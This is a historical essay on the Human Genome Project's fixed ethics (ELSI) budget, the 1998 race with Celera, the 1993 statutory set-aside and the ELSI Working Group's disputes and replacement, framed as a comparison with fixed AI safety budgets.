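# The Human Genome Project's fixed ethics budget during the race with Celera, and what it shows about fixed safety budgets for AI

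## The genome project, its private rival and the ethics budget

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was a publicly funded international effort to map and sequence human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), paid for most of it. Each reserved a fixed share of its genome budget, between 3 and 5 percent, for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. In May 1998, about halfway through the planned 15 years, a private company, later named Celera, set out to sequence the human genome first. From then on, the two agencies were funding ethics research during what most people saw as a race.

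### Reading three billion letters

A genome is all the DNA in an organism, including its genes. DNA contains four chemicals called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about 3 billion pairs of them. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of its bases. The machines of the 1990s could read only short fragments of a chromosome, so scientists had to cut the DNA into pieces, read each piece and reassemble the sequence. Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project from 1993, explained this problem in written answers to Congress, which appear in the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), the record of a hearing on 17 June 1998.

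In 1988, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, expected the work to take 10 to 15 years and cost up to $3 billion (Lambright, 2002, *Managing “Big Science”*). The panel wanted maps of markers at known places along each chromosome before the centres read the letters between the markers. Sequencing human DNA was a small part of the $3 billion, which also had to cover better machines, software, studies of disease and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and a roundworm.

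By 1998 the agencies had spent about $1.9 billion, mostly on maps and methods, as planned, and scientists had sequenced only roughly 3 percent of the human genome. The project was still far too slow. *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), an article in the Department of Energy's newsletter *Human Genome News*, put the previous year's output of finished sequence at about 120 million letters. At that rate 3 billion letters would have taken 25 years. Faster machines made up the difference. By the department's count, the international project took four years to sequence its first billion letters and less than four months to sequence its second.

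The project ended in April 2003, more than two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran NIH's share of the work. But the 2003 sequence covered 92 percent of the genome and still had nearly 400 gaps, the last of which another consortium closed only in 2022, according to NHGRI's *The Big Picture*.

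### Who did the work

DOE moved first, shifting $5.3 million into a genome initiative in 1986. Its predecessor agencies had studied radiation's effects on human genes since the atomic bomb, and its national laboratories were accustomed to large projects and short of nuclear work. Academic biologists were displeased, and Lambright reports that one called the initiative "a scheme for unemployed bomb makers."

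NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, opened a genome office in 1988 under James Watson, who had discovered the double helix with Francis Crick. NIH soon became the senior partner. It supplied about two thirds of the roughly $3 billion that the United States spent, mostly as grants to university centres. DOE supplied the other third, much of it for its own laboratories. The third large funder was the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity in London. It opened the Sanger Centre, a sequencing laboratory near Cambridge, in 1993 and at first took on one sixth of the human genome. By the end, 20 centres in six countries had contributed.

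NIH led the Human Genome Project informally and had no direct control over the laboratories of DOE or the Wellcome Trust. But from 1996 the centres shared one strict rule, to put new sequence into a public database within 24 hours.

### The rival

J. Craig Venter ran a laboratory at NIH until 1992, when he left to head a new non-profit, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR). His partner in the 1998 venture was Perkin-Elmer, a scientific instrument maker whose Applied Biosystems division had just developed a much faster sequencing machine. On 9 May, Venter and Perkin-Elmer announced that they would form a company to "substantially complete" the human sequence within three years. Perkin-Elmer would own about 80 percent of it, according to Perkin-Elmer and TIGR's *Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998). Lambright and the DOE newsletter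 give the planned cost as $300 million, but several newspapers that month reported $200 million.

Venter's method, the whole-genome shotgun, breaks the entire genome at random into small fragments and reads each one. A computer then finds the overlaps and joins the fragments. The public centres also used a shotgun method, but only within stretches of DNA they had already mapped, each about 1/20,000 of the genome, so they knew roughly where every fragment belonged. Skipping the maps saved years but made gaps and misplaced pieces more likely. TIGR had used the method successfully in 1995 on a bacterium with 1.8 million letters, but the human genome is more than 1,600 times as long and full of repeated passages, and most specialists doubted that a computer could assemble it correctly. Venter himself called the approach a hypothesis in his testimony and planned to try it on the fruit fly first.

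Venter promised to release the sequence to the public every three months, so it was less obvious how the company would make money. He told the committee that the company would charge for online access to its database and tools, sell the database system to drug companies, and seek patents on 100 to 300 genes or similar targets that it had studied in depth. Some competitors doubted the business plan. The president of Incyte, which already sold genetic data, told *Business Week* that Venter was really after the Nobel Prize.

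Almost everyone outside the company took the announcement as a challenge to the public project. The company had set itself the same goal, with a deadline four years earlier and at a tenth of the cost. The *New York Times* wrote that the venture would make the public effort partly redundant, and reported that NIH officials were discussing how to "integrate" their programme with Venter's. William Haseltine, who ran another gene company, argued in the same newspaper that Washington should stop sequencing the whole genome and spend the money on disease research. He was not neutral, since he had patents pending on several hundred genes, but his argument could have lost the project its funding.

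The public side responded within days. The Wellcome Trust doubled the Sanger Centre's share to a third of the genome, though yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* notes that the trust was already considering a request to speed up. Collins told Congress in June, "This is not a race." Four months later the agencies published *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998), which moved the finish from 2005 to 2003 and added a "working draft" by the end of 2001. The journalist Smaglik, in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, reported the change alongside the earlier denials that there was a race. The new schedule was very probably a response to Venter, though better machines would have allowed some acceleration anyway.

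A race like this could hurt an ethics budget in two ways. Money spent on ethics could not go to sequencing when the agencies were short of sequence, and a faster project left less time to prepare for its consequences. Ari Patrinos, who ran DOE's part of the project, made the second point to the committee, saying that rapid progress would challenge the ELSI programme to deal with critical issues sooner than planned. The danger that Congress would cut the whole project seems to have passed early, since the subcommittee's chairman closed the June hearing by saying he doubted it would happen.

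### What a set-aside is

A set-aside protected the ethics money. This is a fixed percentage of a budget that an agency reserves for one purpose before it allocates the rest. If an agency has $200 million for the year and a 5 percent set-aside for ethics, it reserves $10 million first, and its other programs compete for the remaining $190 million. If the budget grows to $300 million, the ethics money grows to $15 million without anyone having to argue for the increase, but it also halves if the budget halves.

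The percentage means little without knowing what sum it applies to. If $50 million of the $200 million pays for the agency's own laboratories, and the rule applies only to money for outside researchers, 5 percent comes to $7.5 million.

Without a reserve, philosophers and lawyers would have had to compete with geneticists for genome money, and Collins told the committee that his institute could fund only about one in four of the applications it approved. Watson announced the share in October 1988, and in 1993 Congress passed a law requiring NIH's genome centre to reserve at least 5 percent. DOE kept to 3 percent without such a law. In *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) use the term "the ELSI hypothesis" for the reasoning that reserving money inside the project was the best way to get informed science policy for it. A set-aside cannot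 guarantee that result, because it fixes how much an agency spends on a subject but not who chooses the work or whether anyone acts on the findings.

The main dates, most of them from Lambright and from Dolan and colleagues, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | National Research Council panel endorses the project; Watson takes over NIH's genome office and promises money for ethics |
| 1 October 1990 | The HGP formally begins |
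| April 1992 | Watson resigns |
| April 1993 | Collins takes over at NIH |
| June 1993 | Congress sets the 5 percent minimum for NIH |
| May 1995 | Venter's institute announces the first full genome of a bacterium |
| February 1996 | Project leaders, meeting in Bermuda, agree on release within 24 hours |
| 1997 | NIH's genome centre becomes NHGRI; the working group that advised both agencies on ELSI comes to an end |
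| 9 May 1998 | Venter and Perkin-Elmer announce their company |
| October 1998 | The HGP moves its deadline from 2005 to 2003 |
| 26 June 2000 | Both sides announce drafts at the White House, an official tie |
| February 2001 | Both sides publish their sequences |
| January 2002 | Venter leaves Celera |
| 14 April 2003 | The HGP declares its work complete |

### Implications research and safety work

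ELSI grants paid for implications research, the study of how a technology will affect people and institutions. In 1990, NIH called for proposals on fairness in insurance and employment, the privacy of genetic information, counselling for people who take genetic tests, and past misuses of genetics such as eugenics. A typical question would be whether an insurer may turn away a customer who carries the gene for Huntington's disease. The question is important, but the centres would have produced the same sequence whatever the ethicists concluded.

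Unlike implications research, safety work makes a system itself less dangerous or shows whether it is safe enough to proceed with. For example, an AI developer might test whether a new model would help someone break into a computer network, then retrain the model or hold it back if it would. AI developers can also pay for implications research, such as studies of how their products affect employment, but people who propose that a developer reserve a share of its spending for safety usually mean testing and retraining.

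The genome project's closest equivalent to such testing was paid for from the technical budget. In its first official statement on the new rival, the National Institutes of Health (1998) promised that the sequencing programmes would include checks to keep accuracy at 99.99 percent or better. These checks were part of producing a sequence that scientists could use, and nobody counted them as ethics.

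The line between implications research and safety work is not perfectly sharp, since ELSI research covered consent and anonymity, and rules on these affected whose DNA was sequenced. But the difference greatly affects what a budget rule can do. Implications research takes almost nothing from the project except money, because sequencing can continue while the ethicists write. Safety work can produce a result that stops a release, and for a company in a race the delay may cost far more than the research did. A firm could therefore spend its full percentage and still have a strong reason to ignore the findings. Safety spending is also harder to account for. A legal study of genetic privacy is hard to mistake for sequencing, but work that makes an AI model more reliable may be both safety work and ordinary product development, and a firm with a quota to fill would be tempted to count it as safety.

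The remaining questions are whether the reserved share held once the public project had a rival to beat, and whether the answer carries over from research on ethical, legal and social implications at two government agencies to safety work at competing AI developers.

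## 1988 to 1993: how the share was promised and written into law

The ethics budget began in October 1988, at the press conference that introduced James Watson as head of NIH's genome office. Watson answered a reporter's question by saying that part of the project's money would go to studying its effects on society. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, writes that Watson decided this alone and named a share of 3 to 5 percent on the spot. Other histories mention only "a portion" of the budget, so he may have settled the figure later. Eric Juengst ran NIH's ELSI grants from 1990 to 1994, so he is well informed about the program but also an interested party.

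Others had already raised Watson's concerns. Two feasibility studies came out that year, one by the National Research Council and one by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that worked for Congress. Both had sections on ethics. According to Juengst, the main concerns in those sections were the commercialisation of genetics, the use of test results to stigmatise or exclude people, and the risk that professional or social agendas would override the wishes of the people taking the tests. Witnesses urged Congress to take the same issues seriously. But nobody had suggested that the genome project itself should pay for studying them.

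Juengst recalls that the members of Congress who controlled NIH's funding were as surprised by the set-aside, and as sceptical of it, as the biologists were. Many people later assumed that Congress had imposed it on NIH, which he calls a common mistake.

### Why Watson did it

Watson explained briefly at the time that the problems of genetic privacy already existed, but that people would associate them with the genome program. He said, "We should devote real money to discussing these issues." *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna 1995), a critical assessment by a science policy consultant, also quotes Watson complaining that people feared genetic knowledge instead of seeing it as an opportunity. So from the start he was talking about both the harm genetics might do and the public's view of it.

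The history of eugenics is one explanation of Watson's motive. Dolan and colleagues argue that the project's architects could not ignore this past, because eugenics had been used to justify state sterilisation programs in America and had helped inspire the Holocaust. That is surely right, but it would have applied to anyone in Watson's job. His later actions are better evidence that he was sincere. He wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical about the genome project, on the group that would advise on the ethics program. In 1991 he suggested that the share could rise to 10 percent by 1996. People who had worked closely with him told Hanna that he thought the policy questions were too important to leave to scientists alone.

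Others thought the project needed the ethics money to win funding, and Hanna reports the phrase "unavoidable political tax". *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed NIH's ELSI grants from the 1990s, leaves the question of motive open. But it says that by 1988 the project evidently had to deal with these issues somehow before Congress paid billions for it. Congress had not asked for an ethics budget when Watson committed to one, though he could have expected it to. Within a year or so he was certainly thinking about how Congress would react. When DOE hesitated to fund ethics, he warned that "Congress will chop your head off."

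The third suggestion is that Watson wanted to keep legislators from interfering with the research by showing that scientists were already dealing with its consequences. In the 1970s, biologists had voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the public alarm that followed led to a federal review process. A federal network of genetic services from the same decade gradually lost its funding after bad press about mass screening for carriers of inherited disease. The genome project also had no patients' lobby behind it. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who had studied the project for OTA, warned in *The Human Genome Project: The Formation of Federal Policies* (1991) that public fear of genetic information could break up the consensus supporting the project.

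Protecting the project seems to be the motive that best fits the evidence, though Watson need not have been cynical. Juengst calls the least flattering version of this argument "enlightened scientific self-interest". On this view, the public is more likely to tolerate genetic research if good policies keep genetic information from hurting people, so paying for ethics removes an obstacle to the project, much as paying for a better sequencing machine does. Watson later gave a more principled reason, which was that doing science responsibly means anticipating its social effects and planning for them. But he published this in 1992, with Juengst as co-author, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at a press conference four years earlier.

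All of these motives rested on the assumption that sequencing the genome was worth doing, which limited the research the money could fund. Juengst concedes that the program effectively ruled out any study of whether the public money would do more good elsewhere. When specialists met early on to rank research priorities, they gave no rating to the question of whether the project should go ahead at that time. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, thought this was proper because they saw the project as the wrong body to fund a judgment of its own worth.

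### Three percent, then five

NIH stood by Watson's promise and wrote it into its joint five-year plan with DOE. The ethics share was to start at 3 percent and rise to 5 percent over three years. It reached 5 percent in 1991, according to Dolan and colleagues. The sum was small in the first year, at $1.57 million according to *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014), an article by a member of NHGRI's staff. Juengst describes the percentage as a share of the centre's grant money, which would leave out its own laboratories.

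DOE had made no such promise. In 1989 Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, held a hearing on the genome project. Watson highlighted his plans for ethics in his opening statement, and Gore later asked a DOE official whether the department meant to fund ethics as well as science. When Gore learned that it had set nothing aside, he told the official that the decision would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". He added that he was less interested in a copy of NIH's program than in a comparable commitment of money.

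Gore had been interested in the subject for years, and as a House member he had held a hearing on gene therapy and proposed a presidential commission on human genetic engineering. DOE equivocated for some months after his question and then, in Juengst's words, "was embarrassed into" contributing 3 percent of its genome research funds. It stayed at 3 percent when NIH raised its share to 5.

Scientists and critics of science both disliked the arrangement. In June 1990 Watson described his plans to the directors of the NIH institutes, and one senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the cat was out of the bag, and the official asked why, in that case, he wanted to put it on television. The serious objection was that NIH, by funding so much research on the dangers of genetics and of no other field, might persuade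 the public that genetics was uniquely dangerous. Juengst later answered that people already treated genetic information as unusually powerful, and that the history of eugenics and careless screening programs gave them grounds to be wary.

Critics of the project suspected that the money was meant to buy their silence. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not apply for any, so that nobody could question its independence. Juengst replied that grants put about as much distance between a scholar and the government as public money allows. Outside researchers proposed the projects, other experts judged the proposals, and the agency did not dictate the conclusions. He names several grantees who later criticised the genome project's assumptions or its publicity, and quotes a geneticist who said after a review meeting that he had never seen another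 federal science program "that feeds the dogs that bite it". This is fair evidence that grantees could write what they liked, but the main complaint against the program became that nobody with power over the project had to read it.

### What Congress enacted

For nearly five years the share rested on decisions that officials could reverse. Watson resigned in April 1992, and a successor could have lowered the percentage without breaking any law. Congress removed that option on 10 June 1993 with the NIH Revitalization Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 103-43*, 1993). Section 1521 of the act covers the purpose of the genome centre. Its text is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the part of federal law that covers public health. It was section 287c until 2007, when Congress renumbered it and replaced the centre's name with the institute's, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

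Subsection (a) defines the centre's purpose as characterising the structure and function of the human genome, and lists six activities under it. The first five are typical of a research agency: planning, research grants, training programs, international coordination and telling the public about advances. The sixth is reviewing and funding proposals on the "ethical and legal issues" that the project raises.

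The law does not include the word "social", although the S in ELSI stands for it. Benowitz describes the rule as covering ethical, legal and social implications, which matches the research the institute has funded but is broader than the text. Congress did add "legal issues regarding patents" in brackets, probably because NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, had recently clashed with Watson over patents on cDNA, which is DNA that laboratories copy from the active parts of genes. The clash contributed to Watson's resignation. Hanna found only one grant from the ethics program directly related to patents, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of ties between universities and industry.

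Subsection (c)(1) requires the director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the amounts that Congress appropriates to carry out subsection (a) in a given year. Those amounts cover the centre's whole purpose. Watson's original plan had applied the percentage only to grants for outside researchers, but nothing in the statute's wording sets that limit. In the earlier example of an agency with $200 million, ethics would receive $10 million under the statute's wording and $7.5 million under the older practice.

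Subsection (c)(2) waives the floor for any year in which the director certifies to one House committee and one Senate committee that too few ethics proposals have met the requirements of sections 289 and 289a. These are the usual requirements for NIH funding. Section 289a covers peer review. Section 289 requires an institution seeking a grant for research on people to show that it has a board to protect them. A neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code forbids the government to fund such research unless a majority of that board recommends it.

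So the director may waive the 5 percent floor only if there are too few fundable proposals. Needing more money for sequencing, even to beat a competitor, would not have been a lawful reason. But the two committees only have to receive the certificate, not approve it. Congress also did not define how many proposals are too few, and NIH staff chose the reviewers for each ethics application, so the agency partly controlled whether the test was met. The waiver mentions proposals on "ethical issues" but not legal ones, which might mean that a shortage of ethics proposals would not excuse the director from funding legal ones.

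The 1993 section binds only the director of NIH's genome centre, not DOE, although Boyer and McEwen write that Congress provided a set-aside for the department too. DOE's 3 percent dated from the embarrassment of 1989, and the department kept it by choice.

When the act passed, two months after Francis Collins took over from Watson, NIH was already setting aside 5 percent for ethics. Congress therefore made a voluntary practice compulsory without raising the share. Because the sixth activity consists of reviewing and funding proposals, the act protected a grant program but not the people who advised NIH on ethics.

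### Grants or a commission

The joint five-year plan had promised to "develop initial policy options" as well as fund research, and some members of Congress expected to see those options. In 1990 Representative David Obey, who sat on the subcommittee that funded NIH, pressed Watson for practical results. Watson encouraged his ethics advisers, the ELSI Working Group, to become more active. The group consisted of seven people under Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who headed a foundation for research on hereditary disease. It chose four priorities: the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, privacy, discrimination, and education.

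In October 1991 the House Committee on Government Operations held a hearing on genetic information. Representative Bob Wise asked Healy what would happen if a study commissioned by the ELSI program contained a good idea for a law. She answered that the study would be public and independent. When pressed, she agreed that an official proposal would have to pass through the assistant secretary for health, the secretary and the White House budget office. In its April 1992 report, as Hanna quotes it, the committee found "no existing policy process" for turning ELSI research into recommendations, and no clear timetable or priorities. It called on the two departments to set up a formal advisory commission. The committee held that the interests affected by genetic testing had to take part in making policy, even if they had no part in setting a research agenda.

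Hanna made a fuller case for a commission three years later. Scholars applied for grants to study the topics that interested them and published the results in journals that few policymakers read. The first round of grants gave nearly $900,000 to eight white men at universities and policy institutes. The working group had no proper research staff, and federal rules treated it as temporary.

The program was also slow. Her best example is cystic fibrosis, a fatal inherited disease. A test had become available to identify carriers, healthy people who might pass the disease to their children. The working group held a workshop on the test in September 1990, NIH invited proposals the following April, and the funded studies began in 1992. OTA published a full report on the same subject that August. By early 1993 the test had become cheap and could identify more than 90 percent of carriers, and much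 of the argument over it had died down before the ethics program had any results.

Her model was the President's Commission, a national bioethics body of the early 1980s that held open hearings and wrote reports for general readers. Its report on gene therapy distinguished changes to a patient's body cells from changes that children would inherit. This distinction calmed the debate and gave NIH a basis for rules.

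Juengst thought that critics who asked for a single official channel had misunderstood how genetics policy is made. Some of it is legislation, but much of it is clinical guidelines, rules for researchers and professional habits, and no one commission has authority over all of these. He wanted the program to build a body of knowledge and a community of people who could use it wherever they had a chance to influence policy, and he called this an "un-commission". He also noticed that nearly everyone who complained about the program's lack of a policy mechanism was campaigning for a new national commission, and so had a reason to find the existing program inadequate.

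His favourite example is the ethics of family studies. To find a disease gene, scientists often have to recruit many of a patient's relatives. The federal rules on research with human subjects did not cover the problems this creates, such as whether researchers may ask one cousin to recruit another, or whether they may alter a published family tree so that nobody can recognise the family. The working group had not listed these problems as a priority. Scientists and patients' groups raised them at an ELSI conference in February 1991. A second meeting, in June 1992, showed that research teams had each invented their own, conflicting rules. That October, NIH's genome centre and the federal office for the protection of research subjects brought geneticists and ethicists together. Within about a year, the federal office had added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it sends to every research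 ethics board in the country.

That is fast for government, and it probably would not have happened if the only channel had been a commission with a fixed agenda. Other cases are less clear. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, to treat genetic discrimination as disability discrimination. The agency put none of the group's recommendations into its regulations, but it changed its position in 1995 after years of negotiation in which ELSI grantees took part. In 1993 a task force on insurance concluded that the only secure protection was to stop pricing health cover by individual risk. The Clinton administration took up the argument in its health reform, which failed, and a commission probably could not have saved it.

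A commission might also have failed. In 1985 Congress had created its own bioethics board, partly because of Gore's proposals, and had given it an advisory committee. The members of Congress on the board could not agree about abortion, and the committee ceased to exist without issuing a report. Grants were less vulnerable because one deadlock could not stop all of them.

The critics had the stronger case, though, on speed and access to decision-makers, and Juengst himself accepted that the program had no authority to make policy. The minimum share that Congress set in 1993 did not fix these problems. It guaranteed money for research proposals but gave the working group no legal standing, and the group depended on the agencies it advised for its budget and membership. In 1996 the group came into open conflict with Collins.

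## 1993 to 1997: who controlled the ethics money

The 5 percent that Congress guaranteed in 1993 paid for peer-reviewed grants. Outside experts scored the applications, and then the genome centre's advisory council, made up of outsiders, mostly scientists, recommended which projects to fund. The director, by then Francis Collins, made the final decision, as directors did at every NIH institute.

Ethics grants attracted many applicants. NHGRI's *National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (1996), the minutes of the council's May 1996 meeting, records that the council considered 70 applications, including 21 for ethics grants and 22 for ordinary research projects. Only about 16 percent of ethics applications had won funding in 1994 and 1995. With that many rejected proposals to choose from, Collins would probably have found it hard to use the waiver in the 1993 law, which applied only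 when too few ethics proposals were good enough.

Peer review protected grantees well, though not completely. NIH once cancelled a grant for an ELSI conference on genetics and crime that had already passed review, and later restored it. Juengst takes the national controversy that followed as a sign that this protection was usually reliable. But he also describes less visible pressure on studies of the genome project's history and assumptions. By the mid-1990s, these studies could pass peer review and still need a long defence by NIH staff before they were funded.

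### The Working Group

The ELSI Working Group had no such protection. It had begun in January 1989 as a committee to plan the ethics program, and it reported to NIH's genome council and a similar council at DOE. Dolan and colleagues note that the agencies paid for its activities from their administrative budgets, separately from the money reserved for grants. So NIH could cut the group's funds or close it and still meet the 5 percent minimum. Because the group was temporary under federal law, the agencies technically set up a new one for each meeting.

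The group worked mainly through temporary task forces, each on a single subject. One, whose members included insurers, consumer groups and state regulators, recommended an end to pricing health cover by individual risk. Nancy Wexler, who chaired the Working Group, briefed Hillary Clinton on its report at an awards dinner. DOE led the work on privacy and commissioned researchers to draft a model law on stored genetic information, which became a bill in the Maryland legislature in 1995. Another panel, the Task Force on Genetic Testing, studied how to regulate commercial tests and published draft principles in March 1996.

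The group probably had its clearest success in health insurance. On 11 July 1995 it held a meeting on genetic discrimination with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, where, according to NHGRI, members of families with hereditary breast cancer spoke. The two bodies then published joint recommendations. In March 1996, Senator Tom Harkin asked at a hearing whether the health insurance bill before Congress covered genetic information. It did not, and Collins answered him in writing. Senator Nancy Kassebaum added "genetic information" to the bill as a technical correction. The bill became the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which kept insurers from treating a healthy person's genetic risk as an existing illness.

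Juengst gives the group less credit than this record suggests it deserves. He argues that the group itself did no work, and that its members got things done in other roles, often as holders of ELSI grants or contracts. His observation also points to a weakness in the arrangement, because some of the people who advised on priorities could also benefit from them.

Collins was responsible for much of the group's strength by 1995. He had helped to find a breast cancer gene and felt responsible for exposing women to discrimination, so he wanted practical results from the ethics program. In December 1993 he argued that the Working Group should become a deliberative body that made policy. He gave it two professional staff and paid for them from the budget of his in-house laboratories, although some people had suggested taking the money from the grants.

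Collins also added clinicians, members of the public and genome scientists to the group. Some scientists had lobbied for this because they thought the group was losing touch with genome research. One of them complained that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it." In December 1994 the group adopted a mission statement under which the two agencies' councils delegated the job of proposing policy to it. Juengst thought this was a mistake, since a temporary panel that acted like a national commission would raise expectations it could not meet. His essay making this argument was already in proof in January 1996, a few weeks before the group's chair resigned.

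### The veto and the resignation

Wexler's five-year term as chair ended in 1995, and the group elected Lori Andrews, a law professor, to succeed her. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as aggression and intelligence. The subject was awkward for NIH after the controversy over the conference on genetics and crime, which may have influenced him.

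Andrews also complained that the genome centre was interfering in how the group allocated its budget and in the positions it took, and she resigned in protest in February 1996. In a 1999 book she wrote that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by giving a vote to a genome scientist whom the group had neither nominated nor elected. Collins had planned to bring in scientists since 1993, so the appointment was not a sudden change of policy. But if the director could choose voting members by himself, the group could not be independent of him in any strong sense.

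Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, though he accepted that there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission." He was right about the group's legal position, but the remark was a little awkward coming from someone who had spent two years encouraging the group to behave more like a commission.

Troy Duster, a sociologist who also sat on the genome council, took over as acting chair. He wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre, and he objected to how small the ethics share was. Genetic tests were arriving much faster than treatments, and Duster called the widening gap a "time-bomb". *Nature* quoted him that year as saying that a split of 95 percent for mapping and sequencing and 5 percent for social consequences seemed absurd, and asking, "What about 50:50?"

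Duster can hardly have expected NIH to agree, since it would have had to spend ten times as much on ethics and nearly halve its spending on the science. But the larger share would not have solved Andrews's problem, because Collins would still have made the final decision on every grant and the group would still have relied on the agencies' administrative budgets. Autonomy was the more important of Duster's two demands. In May 1996, he told the council that the group wanted a review of its budget authority and whom it reported to, among other things.

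Andrews also suggested that the program had been weak by design. She reported that Watson told a genetics policy meeting he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson may well have said this, perhaps as a joke. But her account is second-hand, she had fallen out with the program, and the remark fits badly with his conduct in 1990, when he pressed the group to be more active.

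### The evaluation of December 1996

On 30 April 1996 Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at DOE, appointed a committee to evaluate the Working Group. Andrews thought the evaluation might really be an investigation of her resignation. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen call the evaluation part of "a routine five-year planning process". Elke Jordan, the genome centre's deputy director, told the council that May that NIH had been discussing an evaluation before Andrews resigned. NHGRI's minutes also give the administrative reason that the ethics group was the only one of the project's early working groups that remained separate. The others, on subjects such as mapping and sequencing, had finished or become part of the centre's permanent branches. These explanations are plausible, but they all come from NIH staff, who had an interest in making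 the timing look innocent.

The committee was fairly independent. M. Anne Spence, a geneticist on NIH's genome council, and Mark Rothstein, a law professor chosen by DOE's advisers, chaired it and picked the other nine members. One was Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist whose ELSI grant had led him to study how the genome project set its priorities. NIH staff handled documents and logistics, but the members did the interviewing and drafting. They heard from officials of both agencies and past and present members of the Working Group, and held a public forum.

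NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* (12 December 1996) called the ELSI program an integral part of the genome project. The committee wanted the program's research grants to stay there so that ethicists would remain in touch with the science. It criticized the Working Group for having a task so broad that participants were unsure what the group was for and whom it answered to. The group had worked on national policy but had given the agencies too little detailed advice about their grants. The committee also thought the group was in the wrong place, because two agencies whose job was to map and sequence DNA were poorly suited to making policy on health insurance or medical records. The Task Force on Genetic Testing, for example, was a subcommittee of a subcommittee at both agencies.

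The committee took up Andrews's complaints without naming her. It recorded "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, conflicts with the genome centre's own policy work, and staff who did not share essential information. It found strong disagreement over whether staff had told the group enough about the grants, but said that it did not need to resolve the issue. It did not mention the anthology or give a verdict on Collins's conduct.

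The committee's view on the principle was closer to Andrews's. It wrote that an independent, critical assessment had been part of the "social bargain" in undertaking the genome project, though it doubted that a critique from inside the government could ever be totally independent. It made three recommendations.

The agencies should restructure the Working Group as a research evaluation committee of at most 12 members, with one dedicated staff member. The committee would judge the quality of the ethics grants, plan future research and advise the agencies on how to publicise the results. Its members would serve as experts, not as representatives of particular constituencies, and it would not be responsible for developing policy.

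The committee recommended that NIH's director consider setting up a permanent way for the institutes to share information on the ethics of genetic research. By then, several institutes were doing such research, and the committee feared they would adopt different standards on matters such as consent and confidentiality.

The third recommendation, on policy, was that the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose department includes NIH, should establish an Advisory Committee on Genetics and Public Policy in the secretary's office. The committee would have 15 to 18 members, a substantial budget and a federal charter, and it could create its own task forces. Its subjects would include privacy, discrimination, education and access to genetic services. The evaluators thought this was as much independence as a body could have within the government. The proposal was close to what Congress's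 Committee on Government Operations and Kathi Hanna had asked for years earlier.

### What replaced the Working Group

The remaining members of the Working Group resigned after the evaluation because they expected the new structure to replace them. The genome council endorsed all three recommendations in February 1997, and by that summer the group had stopped advising the agencies, running task forces and coordinating policy options. NHGRI's *ELSI Planning and Evaluation History* later reported that the evaluators had recommended "discontinuing" the group, a stronger word than their own "restructured". The difference mattered little in practice, because the restructured body would have lost the policy work anyway.

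In July 1997 the two agencies' councils set up the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG), chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters. It could review grants and help write the ethics goals in the genome project's next five-year plan, but it had no mandate to propose laws or regulations. The policy work went to other bodies, as the following table shows.

| Body | Dates | Whom it advised | Its task |
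|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI Working Group | 1989–1997 | Genome councils at NIH and DOE | Research priorities, task forces, policy options |
| ERPEG | July 1997 to early 2000 | The same two councils | Review of ethics grants and research goals |
| Trans-NIH Bioethics Committee | From July 1997 | NIH | Bioethics across the institutes |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing | From June 1998 | Secretary of HHS | Policy on genetic tests |
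| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society | 2002–2011 | Secretary of HHS | Policy on genetics as a whole |

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these changes. On the first, Collins and Patrinos ordered the evaluation because they wanted to end a group that could set an agenda different from NIH's. The Working Group had acted much like an independent commission, with its task forces on insurance and privacy, while its successors at NHGRI mainly assessed grants and suggested priorities to the council. On the second reading, the evaluation moved the policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Dolan and colleagues let the reader decide whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence. They are not complete outsiders, since their article comes partly from a centre that NHGRI funds.

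The first reading is hard to prove as an account of motive. Collins had given the group staff and a policy role when he could have left it weak. The evaluators he appointed also recommended a policy body more independent than the one he had quarrelled with. Boyer and McEwen write that the project's leaders had grown frustrated with slow progress on policy, which would explain why they first strengthened the group and later wanted a different arrangement. Andrews's resignation may still have made Collins keener to end the group.

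The first reading better describes the effect. The agencies had a committee to review grants within seven months of the report, but the secretary's committee took 18 months and covered only genetic testing. No committee had a scope close to the Working Group's until 2002. Collins could not create a secretary's committee himself, so the delay was not necessarily his fault. Dolan and colleagues also count the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a presidential advisory body, among the groups that took over policy work. But it already existed when the evaluators were writing, so the reorganisation did not add it.

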